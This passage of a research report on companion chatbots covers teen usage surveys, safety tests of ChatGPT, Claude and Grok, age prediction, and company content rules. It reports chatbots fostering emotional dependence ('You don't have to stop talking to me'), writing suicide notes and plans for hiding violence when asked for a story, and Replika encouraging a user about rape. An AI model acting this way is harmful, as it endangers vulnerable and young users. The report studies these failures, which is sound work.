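For everyone together, the odds ratio is (40/460) / (20/480), or about 2.1, so romance appears to double the risk. But the ratio is 1 both among the very lonely and among the others. Lonely people were more likely both to die and to have a chatbot partner, and the partner made no difference. A real study would therefore have to match cases and controls on earlier loneliness, depression and self-harm, as well as age and sex.

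A case-control study would need chat logs for both the people who died and the controls. If it relied on chats found by relatives, it would miss those of the controls, whose phones nobody searches for explanations. The people who classify the chats shouldn't know who died. They should record romance, encouragement of self-harm and crisis responses separately, and note when each romance began, because it may have started only after the person became suicidal. To test crisis responses, researchers would compare people who disclosed similar suicidal thoughts and received different replies, because almost nobody in an ordinary control group would have disclosed any.

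If 4% of controls had romantic chats, the study would need about 630 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, before any adjustment for loneliness. With 14,000 deaths a year among 100 million users, there would be enough cases. But researchers would have to link chat logs that only the chatbot companies hold to complete death records that only public authorities hold. That would require cooperation from both and strict protection of very private conversations.

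A single companion app probably has too few users for a change in their suicide rate to be detectable. Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers when it removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. At the US rate, about 35 of them would die by suicide in a year, or three a month. Even if the removal had doubled the rate for a month, there would have been about three extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

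## What teenagers use and what safety tests find

Teenagers account for several of the deaths blamed on chatbots, but nearly all research on companion chatbots covers adults. The evidence on minors comes mostly from surveys of how many use chatbots and tests in which adults pose as teenagers and record the chatbots' replies.

### How many use chatbots for company

Gallup published the largest recent survey, of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in November 2026 with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The sample was 15,925 people, according to Antipov (2026) in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian news article.

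Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. People in different countries may also understand "companion" differently. Among people with an AI companion, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, published in October 2026, describes a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the share was nearly three-quarters by age 13. These figures combine chatbots with companions, so they include children who only asked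 ChatGPT for help with math as well as those who had a simulated romance.

Small changes in a survey question can change the result a lot. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* describes an earlier Common Sense survey, which found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had interacted with AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. If that is right, almost as many teenagers had tried a companion as had tried any chatbot by October 2026. More likely, many respondents were thinking of ordinary assistants. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), only 16% of American teenagers said they used chatbots for casual conversation. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* (2026), a news summary, puts the share who rely on AI for emotional support or advice at 12%.

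Few surveys separate romance from friendship. One that does is the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hand in Hand* (2025), in which 19% of American high-school students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for a romantic relationship. The figure for companionship was 42%. But "someone they knew" inflates both. If one student in 100 had an AI partner, and each student knew about the habits of 20 others, the expected share answering yes would be

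1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) surveyed British adults aged 18 to 24, and one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions with AI companions. This figure does not cover under-18s, and "intimate" is ambiguous. In Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026), nearly half of 11- to 25-year-olds in four countries had discussed "intimate or personal matters" with a chatbot, which could include arguments with their parents.

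| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever interacted with an AI companion | Americans aged 13–17 | 72% |
| Used AI as a companion | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | 33% |
| Had a romantic relationship with AI, or knew someone who had | American high-school students | 19% |
| Used a chatbot for casual conversation | Americans aged 13–17 | 16% |
| Used AI for emotional support or advice | American teenagers | 12% |
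| Had intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion | Britons aged 18–24 | 10% |

Violent games are probably much more common in teenagers' lives than chatbot romance, though gaming surveys rarely count violent games separately. In a Pew survey published in 2024, 85% of American teenagers played video games. When teenage players named their three favourite games in a 2008 survey, 32% included at least one that the industry rated as suitable only for people aged 17 or over. That figure leaves out cartoonish shooters with milder ratings, and the share would be far higher under the broad definition of violence in *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior*.

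### Why age might change the risk

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint and resistance to pressure kept improving into adulthood. A 16-year-old may therefore understand that a chatbot is software and still find it harder than an adult would to log off when it responds with pleas to stay.

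The presence of other people also affects teenagers more than adults. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game alone or with friends watching. Having friends watch increased risk-taking much more among 13- to 16-year-olds than among adults over 24. It is unknown whether a chatbot that talks like a friend has a similar effect. However, KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* cites Common Sense research in which 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

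Common Sense's assessment of ChatGPT's teen mode instead argues that adolescents learn to handle disagreement and disappointment by dealing with friends who have moods and limits, and that a companion that is always warm and available gives them no practice. This is the displacement theory, but with higher stakes for teenagers, because an adult who neglects her friends for a year already knows how to make new ones. The argument is plausible for romance in particular, since many teenagers have no earlier relationship to compare the chatbot with. But nobody has followed teenagers with chatbot partners into their first human relationships to see whether they handle those relationships worse.

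The closest evidence concerns social media. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later in girls aged 11 to 13, in boys aged 14 to 15, and in both at 19. If chatbots worked similarly, a study that looked only at adults or averaged all teenagers could miss an effect that appears only at certain ages.

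The same reasons for expecting more harm in adolescence apply to violent games, but in studies that followed about 21,000 young people, the average association with later aggression was only 0.06 to 0.08. Minors' immaturity is a good reason to study them separately, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Researchers have barely begun to study companion chatbots among minors. The trials and surveys of chatbot users described earlier recruited adults or university students, and even Chen and Hiniker's interviews about young people's romances included no one under 18. AIBM (2025), an American institute concerned with boys and men, calls the evidence on companions "weak" and urges rapid evaluation among minors. This research is slow partly because studies of minors normally need a parent's consent, and teenagers who hide a chatbot relationship from their parents are unlikely to ask for it.

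Surveys of minors find signs of reliance on AI, but not especially on companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's *New Youth Research Identifies Signs of AI Dependency* reports that 28% of children who use AI for homework every day find it hard when they can't use it, which is practical reliance on a tool rather than emotional dependence.

### Posing as a teenager on ChatGPT

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that turn on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT's teen accounts that summer, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch and compared the answers. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch. Most of the test accounts listed an age of 13 or 17.

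The protections held best for romance. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch. When a tester confessed to a crush, it declined and offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". But the filter seems to depend on romantic wording. It caught "I want to kiss you", but ChatGPT answered "Are you cheating on me?" as though it were the user's partner. If such exchanges count as romantic roleplay, ChatGPT did not refuse all of it.

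Violent roleplay got past ChatGPT's safeguards more easily. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent roleplay and sexual roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT refused in one sentence and began narrating the scene in the next. It also agreed to play a father protecting his daughter during a carnival shooting, after promising to keep the violence non-graphic. The assessment describes these failures through examples, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT successfully refused violent scenes.

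Both scenes clearly broke the rule, but the one with the gun is more worrying because it involves self-harm, which could matter a great deal if the user were suicidal. In the carnival story, the father finds cover and waits for the emergency services, and nothing in the research on violent games suggests that writing this would harm a typical 17-year-old.

ChatGPT blocked romance but still mostly talked like a friend, which can also lead to dependence. Common Sense tested accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old with 168 prompts about development and relationships, and most answers were functionally identical before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both times. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive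 brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the user's attachment to ChatGPT.

Common Sense rated the product an "unacceptable risk", mainly for how it handled crises, not for romance or violent stories. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
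| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but the new settings may not have caused it. Common Sense acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense also didn't calculate how consistently different testers scored the same reply.

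The parental alerts failed more visibly. Common Sense testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent accounts received no alerts. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a delay that parents would want to know about. Common Sense found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and stood by its interpretation.

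*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. For romance, this is partly good, since the old version also refused it.

### Claude and Grok

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in March, covers tests from January and February and rates Claude a moderate risk. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so the testers had to give false ages to open accounts for their teenage personas. When conversations turned romantic or dependent, Claude consistently explained that it was an AI and pointed the user towards other people, and it didn't gradually give way under pressure.

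Here too, Claude wrote realistic suicide notes, ransom letters and detailed plans for hiding evidence of violence when testers said they were writing a story, though it refused when asked directly. Someone could use such material outside the story. Games researchers study a different concern, which is whether imagining violence makes a person more aggressive. A battle scene with no usable instructions raises only that second concern.

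Claude often refused to give information about harmful substances to a tester who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, then gave it when the same tester opened a new chat. Its age checks were also inconsistent, and it kept talking to users even after strong evidence that they were under 18. The assessment includes no response from Anthropic. It also gives no failure rates, so readers can't compare its results numerically with those for ChatGPT.

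Tests on new accounts may also miss what happens over months. Some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had formed romantic relationships with Claude or ChatGPT, even though the chatbots' limits held in Common Sense's tests. These users may have had earlier versions, or the limits may weaken as a relationship develops.

xAI's chatbot Grok did much worse. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January that it was poor at identifying users under 18 and frequently produced sexual and violent material. With both themes getting through, romance can't be singled out as the one that companies fail to block.

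### What a safety score measures

Companies run similar tests themselves. Common Sense credits OpenAI with committing to include under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside new models. In a typical evaluation, the company collects prompts on a subject such as sexual content, violence or emotional reliance, has the model answer them, and uses another model to judge whether each answer breaks the company's policy. The score is the share of answers that pass, so a score of 0.95 means 5% failed.

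These safety tests measure how well a model obeys a rule on prompts the company chose, often because earlier models had got them wrong. Scores for two subjects aren't comparable unless the prompts are equally difficult and the rules equally strict. A model could score lower on violence than on sex because its developers wrote harder prompts about violence.

The number of failures in real use also depends on how often people send such prompts:

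failures = messages × share of messages on the subject × (1 − score)

Suppose teenagers send a chatbot 100 million messages a day. One in 1,000 is a request for a violent scene and one in 10,000 is a request for a sexual one. If the model scores 0.95 on violence and 0.80 on sex, it would write more forbidden violent replies (5,000 a day) than forbidden sexual ones (2,000 a day), even though it scores much worse on sex.

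Neither number measures how many teenagers were harmed. A strict test of violent roleplay would fail both the carnival scene and a reply that coached a boy to attack a classmate. "You don't have to stop talking to me" might pass a test for emotional reliance and still matter to a lonely 13-year-old who reads something like it every night. To measure harm, researchers would have to study what happens to the teenagers, preferably by randomly assigning accounts to stricter or looser settings and following the users for months.

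### Guessing a user's age

Protections for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would automatically move suspected minors into the under-18 version. A machine-learning model predicts each user's age from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and the topics of conversation.

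Common Sense tried to trigger the switch to ChatGPT's teen version on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but none of the accounts switched.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one stage classed about 12% of minors as adults. That rate makes the test result unlikely, because if each account had a 12% chance of being missed, the system would miss all three only about once in 580 attempts (0.12³). The rate may be much higher among minors who lie about their age, or the system may need more than a week of activity. The system may also have been right, since the testers were adults and may have behaved like adults without noticing.

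Even a 12% error rate could affect many young people. In a separate 2026 survey on AI use, which Common Sense Media cites in its assessment, 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 said they had used ChatGPT. Roughly 38 million people in the United States are that age, so about 15 million have used it. If all of them were active users, about 1.8 million would get the adult version.

OpenAI could catch more minors by treating users whose age is uncertain as under 18, but it would also restrict more adults by mistake. The table assumes 15 million minors and 100 million adult users. Only the 12% rate comes from a report about the real system, and the other rates are invented to show the trade-off.

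| Minors classed as adults | Minors missed | Adults classed as minors | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.8 million | 5% | 5 million |
| 6% | 0.9 million | 10% | 10 million |
| 2% | 0.3 million | 20% | 20 million |

In the first row, 13.2 million minors and 5 million adults would get the teen version, so more than a quarter of its users would be adults. In the last row, adults would outnumber minors. A misclassified adult can leave the teen version by verifying their age through an outside company, but some won't want to give identity documents to a service they use for private conversations.

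The 1.8 million missed minors aren't all cases of harm either. If one in ten wanted a romantic or sexual conversation, the error would matter for romance in about 180,000 cases, and only where the adult version allowed what the teen version blocked. The other 1.62 million would still lose protections unrelated to romance, including the limits on violent roleplay.

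## Separating the effect of romance from the effect of the chatbot

Researchers have mostly studied violence in games and films, and romance in chatbots, so the two sets of results differ in both theme and medium. Suppose people with chatbot partners are lonelier than people who play Grand Theft Auto. Romance could be the cause, but so could features of the chatbot, which is available at any hour, stores details from last week's conversations and may send messages begging the user not to leave.

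Separating the effect of the theme from the effect of the medium requires four kinds of evidence. In the table, "fixed media" means films, books and games, whose makers finish the content in advance. A game reacts to what the player does, but it doesn't hold a conversation with them about their own life.

| | Fixed media | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Violence** | Many experiments and follow-up studies, with small or negligible effects on minor aggression | Descriptions of what people write, but little on what it does to them |
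| **Romance or sex** | Decades of research on pornography and sexual aggression, with disputed results | Surveys, interviews and chat logs, but no romance in the trials described earlier |

Two cells in the same column differ only in theme, and two in the same row differ only in medium. People arguing about chatbot rules usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both theme and medium.

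Some comparisons would be impossible even with a complete table, because researchers who study games mostly measure harm to other people, while those who study companion chatbots mostly measure harm to the user.

### Pornography and written erotica

Most research on sexual material in fixed media is about whether pornography leads to sexual aggression, which includes verbal pressure as well as physical force. *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography were more sexually aggressive, and the association was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*, a study of German university students, reports the meta-analysis's effect size as r = 0.28. With the even split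 used earlier, 64 of every 100 heavier users would be in the more aggressive half.

That correlation is more than three times the 0.08 disputed in games research, but the 0.08 was adjusted for earlier aggression and other factors. A fairer comparison is with the correlation of 0.24 between participants in the Czech study of games. The within-person results in that study gave little evidence that violent play caused the aggression, so a correlation of this size may be weak evidence of cause.

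Follow-up studies should help here too, but accounts of what Wright's team found in them differ. Saqib and Davidson (2023) report in *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* that the link was weaker in follow-up studies than in one-off surveys, while the German study reports no significant difference between the two designs. Both accounts could be right if the link was weaker, but not by a statistically significant amount.

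Christopher Ferguson and the criminologist Richard Hartley reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), which covers more than 50 studies going back to the 1970s. They found no evidence that non-violent pornography was associated with sexual aggression, and violent pornography was only weakly correlated with it. The evidence was particularly weak in follow-up studies. Associations tended to be weaker in better-designed studies and stronger in studies that cited only one side of the debate. In population studies, sexual aggression was lower where pornography was more available, though these studies have the same limits as the crime data on games.

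UTSA (2020), the Texas university where Hartley works, announced that the findings suggested "no connection" between pornography and sexual violence. The announcement left out the weak correlation for violent pornography, which is the most interesting result for a comparison of themes. Wright and colleagues also thought that violent content might make matters worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the correlation exists because violent pornography teaches men to be aggressive or because aggressive men seek it out, and Ferguson and Hartley write that we can't tell which from the evidence. The confluence model, which Saqib and Davidson tested, combines these explanations. In this model, the men most likely to be sexually aggressive are hostile to women and prefer sex without commitment, and pornography adds to the risk mainly in men who already have both traits.

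In an early survey of 2,927 men, heavy pornography use went with more sexual aggression among the high-risk men, which supported the model. A later study followed two groups of Croatian teenagers and found no effect of pornography at any level of risk. Saqib and Davidson's own survey of 412 young men suggests that the reasons for use matter. Men who used pornography to manage their moods were more likely to report sexual aggression, whether or not they had the other two traits.

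Neither explanation of the correlation suggests that sexual content is the main cause of aggression. If violent pornography teaches aggression, most of that effect probably comes from the violence. If aggressive men seek it out, the pornography may have no effect. This research therefore gives little reason, based on harm to other people, to restrict sexual stories more tightly than violent ones.

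Games offer a more direct comparison, because researchers have studied both violent and sexualised games. Ferguson, Sauer and colleagues pooled studies of sexualised games in *Does sexualization in video games cause harm in players?* PsyPost reports that they found no sign that such games make players misogynistic or harm their mental health. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022) covered sexualised media from magazines to games in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*. They found an average effect (r) of 0.16 on aggressive thoughts, attitudes and behaviour, and concluded that sexualised media was especially harmful when it was also violent.

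This debate largely repeats the one over violent games, in which Kepes and Bushman also defended the research and Ferguson and Sauer also disputed it. This one is more about scantily dressed characters than about sex or love.

Written erotica is the closest non-interactive counterpart to most chatbot roleplay, but researchers have seldom studied it separately from pictures and films. A simple survey wouldn't be enough to establish whether reading it changes how people behave. If women who had read an erotic novel were more likely than other women to have had an abusive partner, the abuse might have come before the book.

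None of this research measures attachment. A pornographic film can't converse with its viewers or remember them, so the results can't show whether romance with a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

### What people write to explicit chatbots

*When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the little evidence on violent roleplay with chatbots. In May 2024, the researchers searched FlowGPT, a site where people share chatbots they have customised, for chatbots tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work). They kept 376 with at least 1,000 conversations each, and the average was about 70,000. About three-quarters of these chatbots played a character, and another 17% wrote stories on request.

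The team also collected 307 conversations that users had made public. It used two automated detectors, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a Google moderation tool, to look for sexual, violent and insulting text.

| Share of the 307 conversations in which | GPT-4o-mini | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|
| The user wrote sexual content | 47% | 39% |
| The chatbot wrote sexual content | 64% | 44% |
| The user wrote violent content | 21% | 14% |
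| The chatbot wrote violent content | 19% | 5% |

Chatbots wrote sexual content more often than users did. In 17% to 23% of conversations, the chatbot wrote something sexual although the user hadn't. Violence came more often from users, one of whom wanted to swing a character called Bratty Sister into a window.

The figures for violence in the chatbots' replies are unreliable. When the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on a test set, agreement was 0.24 for violence in the chatbots' replies and 0.78 for violence in users' messages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also read 90 conversations and found violence in the user's messages in nine and in the chatbot's replies in six, so violence probably is more common in users' messages.

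The sample can't show how common violent roleplay is. Every chatbot in it had an adult tag, which would exclude most ordinary battle scenes, and people who publish their conversations may differ from those who keep them private.

Li and colleagues suggest that such chatbots may serve as a "vent" for violent thoughts but might also make antisocial behaviour seem normal. If people are venting, they should be less aggressive after a violent chat, whereas the General Aggression Model predicts that they should be more aggressive. Li and colleagues didn't measure users' behaviour afterwards, and they list the effect on real-world behaviour as a question for future research.

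Research on violent video games is the obvious substitute for research on simulated violence with chatbots, but its results may not carry over. In a game, the player shoots strangers that a developer invented. A chatbot user can write the violence himself and name the victim after his brother. Writing such a story might be a better rehearsal for real violence than playing a game, or it might only reveal a grudge the user already had.

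### Roleplay of sexual violence

A roleplay of rape belongs in both rows of the table, so a company that permits violence and restricts sex must decide which rule applies. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a Swansea University report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, treats such roleplay as a form of abuse in itself. It uses the term "chatbot-simulated" violence for roleplay in which a chatbot helps to act out rape, incest or child sexual abuse.

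Chatbots for abusive sexual roleplay are easy to find. McGlynn and colleagues report that Chub AI, a site for character chatbots, offers rape and incest as menu options for new characters. They also cite the research company Graphika, which found more than 10,000 chatbots across five services that presented as sexualised minors or took part in roleplay involving them. On another app, EVA AI, a character objected when a journalist introduced a rape scenario, but the app let the conversation continue.

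The Swansea team argues that these roleplays can desensitise users, let them rehearse abuse and make it seem normal. It expects a greater risk than with ordinary pornography because the chatbot responds personally and the user takes part. Social learning theory partly supports this. According to the German study, the more realistic people find what they see, the more likely they should be to copy it.

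This hypothesis is plausible, but the report has no measurements of users before and after such roleplay. McGlynn and colleagues searched for research on chatbots and violence against women and girls, found 2,345 possible studies and kept 16. Six of those covered only Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The search also excluded studies of people abusing chatbots, which might have been the most relevant to the claim about rehearsal. The researchers didn't have time to interview victims safely, and they write that the nature and prevalence of non-consensual scenarios need more research.

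The nearest evidence is therefore the weak correlation between violent pornography and sexual aggression, which may exist only because people already prone to aggression seek out such material. A chatbot could have a larger effect than pornography for the reasons the Swansea team gives, or a smaller one if users treat the scene as fiction.

Roleplay can raise concerns beyond its effects on the user. For example, a roleplay that depicts a real woman without her consent wrongs her even if the user never goes near her.

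*Invisible No More* also describes an exchange outside any story, in which a user asked Replika whether it would be "hot" if he raped women and it answered enthusiastically. A novelist can have a villain say such things without endorsing them, but here the chatbot was encouraging the user directly. That would be dangerous whether the chatbot was playing a lover, a friend or a homework tutor.

### Romance compared with friendship and coaching

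Romantic relationships with chatbots can also be compared with other kinds of relationships with chatbots. *Frictionless Love* does this with 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3, to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges between a person and a companion. The model assigned each exchange one role, and the researchers grouped the roles into ten types. Friends made up 36% of the exchanges, romantic partners 31%, coaches 13%, and soulmates, a separate type, about 2%.

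The model then checked for six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation with the chatbot, using it to regulate mood, growing attachment to it, anxiety without it, disruption to the rest of the person's life, and inability to quit.

Exchanges with chatbots acting as romantic partners stood out for involving mood (38%), the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts (29%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life, such as damage to relationships or work, was more common with chatbots acting as coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). If these figures are right, romance is associated with stronger feelings about the chatbot, but not with the most disruption.

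The percentages are hard to interpret, however. The paper presents them as a distribution across the six signs, so coaches could have a high share of disruption partly because their users wrote less about mood. The statistical test covers all the roles and signs together, so it doesn't show that romance differs from friendship on any particular sign.

The threshold for a sign of addiction was also low. One person sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The researchers count this as two signs, although it also describes an ordinary crush. They checked a sample of the model's labels for addiction signs against human judgements, and 80% were correct.

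The most serious problem for comparing romance with friendship is that the model assigned a role to each exchange, not to the whole relationship. If a woman's chatbot boyfriend helps her plan her week, the model could label that exchange "coach". One of the paper's examples of coaching, "he's not just here to validate me", could easily describe a boyfriend. Some of the disruption attributed to coaches may therefore have happened in romances.

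The Reddit sample is also skewed. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika community, and for Character.AI the researchers kept only popular posts, which may favour dramatic stories. People whose lives were already in disorder might also have been more likely to want a coach.

*Frictionless Love* is therefore weak evidence on whether romance is more addictive than friendship, though it counts slightly against the assumption that practical roles are safe. The researchers still suggest stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic companions. That recommendation fits their results on attachment better than their results on disruption.

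### An experiment with both factors

Random assignment could separate the effect of a roleplay's theme from the effect of the relationship that develops with the character. Adult volunteers would roleplay with a chatbot for half an hour a day for eight weeks. Researchers would randomly assign each person to either romantic stories or violent adventures, and separately to either a new character every day or the same character throughout, with a memory of earlier conversations.

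Suppose that loneliness then rose by these invented amounts:

| | New character every day | Same character for eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1 point | 5 points |
| Violent adventure | 0 points | 4 points |

The effect of each factor is the difference between its two averages:

effect of romance = (1 + 5)/2 − (0 + 4)/2 = 1 point

effect of a lasting relationship = (5 + 4)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 4 points

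In this example, four of the five points separating a lasting romance from one-off violent adventures come from the lasting relationship, not the romance. A comrade who fought beside the user for eight weeks would therefore do nearly as much harm as a lover. A researcher who compared only the lasting romance with the one-off adventures might blame romance for the whole difference.

The experiment would also show whether romance makes a lasting relationship riskier. That is the interaction between the two factors:

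interaction = (5 − 1) − (4 − 0) = 0

If the figure for a lasting romance were 8 points instead of 5, the interaction would be 3 points. Romance would then deserve special concern in long relationships but not in single scenes.

Adding two groups would fill more of the original table. One group could roleplay non-violent, platonic stories, which would allow a direct comparison between romance and friendship. The other could read transcripts of someone else's roleplay, seeing the same words without a chatbot answering them. Any difference between the readers and the people who wrote those chats would then come from taking part, not from the theme.

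Every group should use the same underlying model, with the same rules about flattery and about what it writes when the user says goodbye. Otherwise, a chatbot playing a lover might also be clingier than one playing a knight, and the study couldn't separate the effect of romance from the effect of clinginess. The researchers should also measure aggression, loneliness, dependence and time with other people in every group, because existing studies of simulated violence and simulated romance measure different outcomes.

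Such a trial would need about 1,225 people in total across its four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of theme or of relationship length of d = 0.16, about the size of the disputed effect of games. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 4,900 people, because an interaction is the difference between two differences, each with its own margin of error.

Participants would have to accept either theme before being randomly assigned one, so the results would leave out people who want a chatbot lover but hate violent stories. They may be the ones most affected by romance. Ending the trial could also distress participants. Replika users grieved when their companions changed without warning, so the researchers would need to tell participants from the start when the character will disappear, and offer support to those who miss it.

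## Whether company rules match the evidence

Chatbot companies have written their rules without results from any such trial. Some rules restrict a theme regardless of its effect, and others restrict how the chatbot treats the user.

### What adults may ask for

Anthropic's ban on sexual content makes no exception for fiction. It covers sex acts, erotic chats and anything "related to sexual fetishes or fantasies". Sexual violence falls under the clause on graphic violence, so that clause allows a novelist's rape scene if it doesn't glorify the rape, but the scene still breaks the ban on depicting sex acts. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, dates the current policy to 12 November 2026. An older Anthropic policy already barred pornographic content, so the ban probably predates most research on companion chatbots.

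The policy has no rule against romance that isn't erotic. A developer could build a chatbot boyfriend on Claude that tells an adult user "I love you" every night, provided the app discloses that it is software. The ban therefore covers explicit scenes, whose effects researchers have hardly studied, but not the affectionate daily exchanges that are closer to what the trials tested.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers both themes in one rule. The version dated 27 October 2025 bars erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. The rule covers any erotica but only *extreme* gore, so it allows an ordinary sword fight but not an ordinary explicit love scene.

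The artistic exception is also narrower than it sounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, and the model is supposed to write a sensual version without explicit detail. Most people would call a short story art, so OpenAI evidently requires more than a fictional setting for the exception to apply.

OpenAI can relax its rule against love scenes for some users, for instance according to age, but users and outside developers can't override it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models, which is a demanding standard for this rule to meet.

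xAI has been more permissive. In July 2025 it gave Grok a flirtatious animated companion called Ani.

### What teenagers may ask for

Companies have changed their rules for minors faster, often after a scandal. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal "Content Risk Standards" had permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages and announced temporary measures. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta would train its chatbots to avoid flirting sexually with minors or describing self-harm to them, and would keep minors away from user-made chatbots designed for sexual roleplay.

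People didn't need a measurement of harm to object to the original guidelines. A company wouldn't let an employee flirt with a 12-year-old on its behalf, even if a study found that most 12-year-olds were unharmed.

Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. The following month it began offering them guided interactive stories instead. Because the rule restricts a format, a 15-year-old can't have a chatbot girlfriend or best friend but can still take part in fiction. The rule fits the research on displacement better than a ban on romance alone would, since time with a chatbot friend can also replace time with people. But it does nothing about minors who lie about their age, as Kentucky points out in its lawsuit, and because the company is bankrupt, the rule's future depends on whoever buys the company.

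*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, December 2025) sets out four commitments for users under 18: to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. It lists romantic or sexualised roleplay among the subjects that need extra care, along with self-harm, explicit content and eating disorders. According to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the rules for minors forbid ChatGPT to engage in romance, to encourage users to depend on it emotionally, or to present itself as human or sentient. The ban on romance covers a whole category of interaction, while the other two rules cover specific behaviours.

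In March 2026 OpenAI also released six teen safety policies for outside developers, who can give them to a model that flags forbidden content. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists a single policy for "romantic or violent roleplay" but separate policies for graphic sexual content and graphic violence.

None of the six policies covers emotional reliance. An app could follow them all and still offer a 14-year-old a chatbot written to act as his platonic best friend and beg him not to log off. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.ai, an organisation that advised on the policies, called content rules "an important first step". She said everyone.ai had written its own initial policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

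### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI wrote in that month's Model Spec that many people had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow both erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings.

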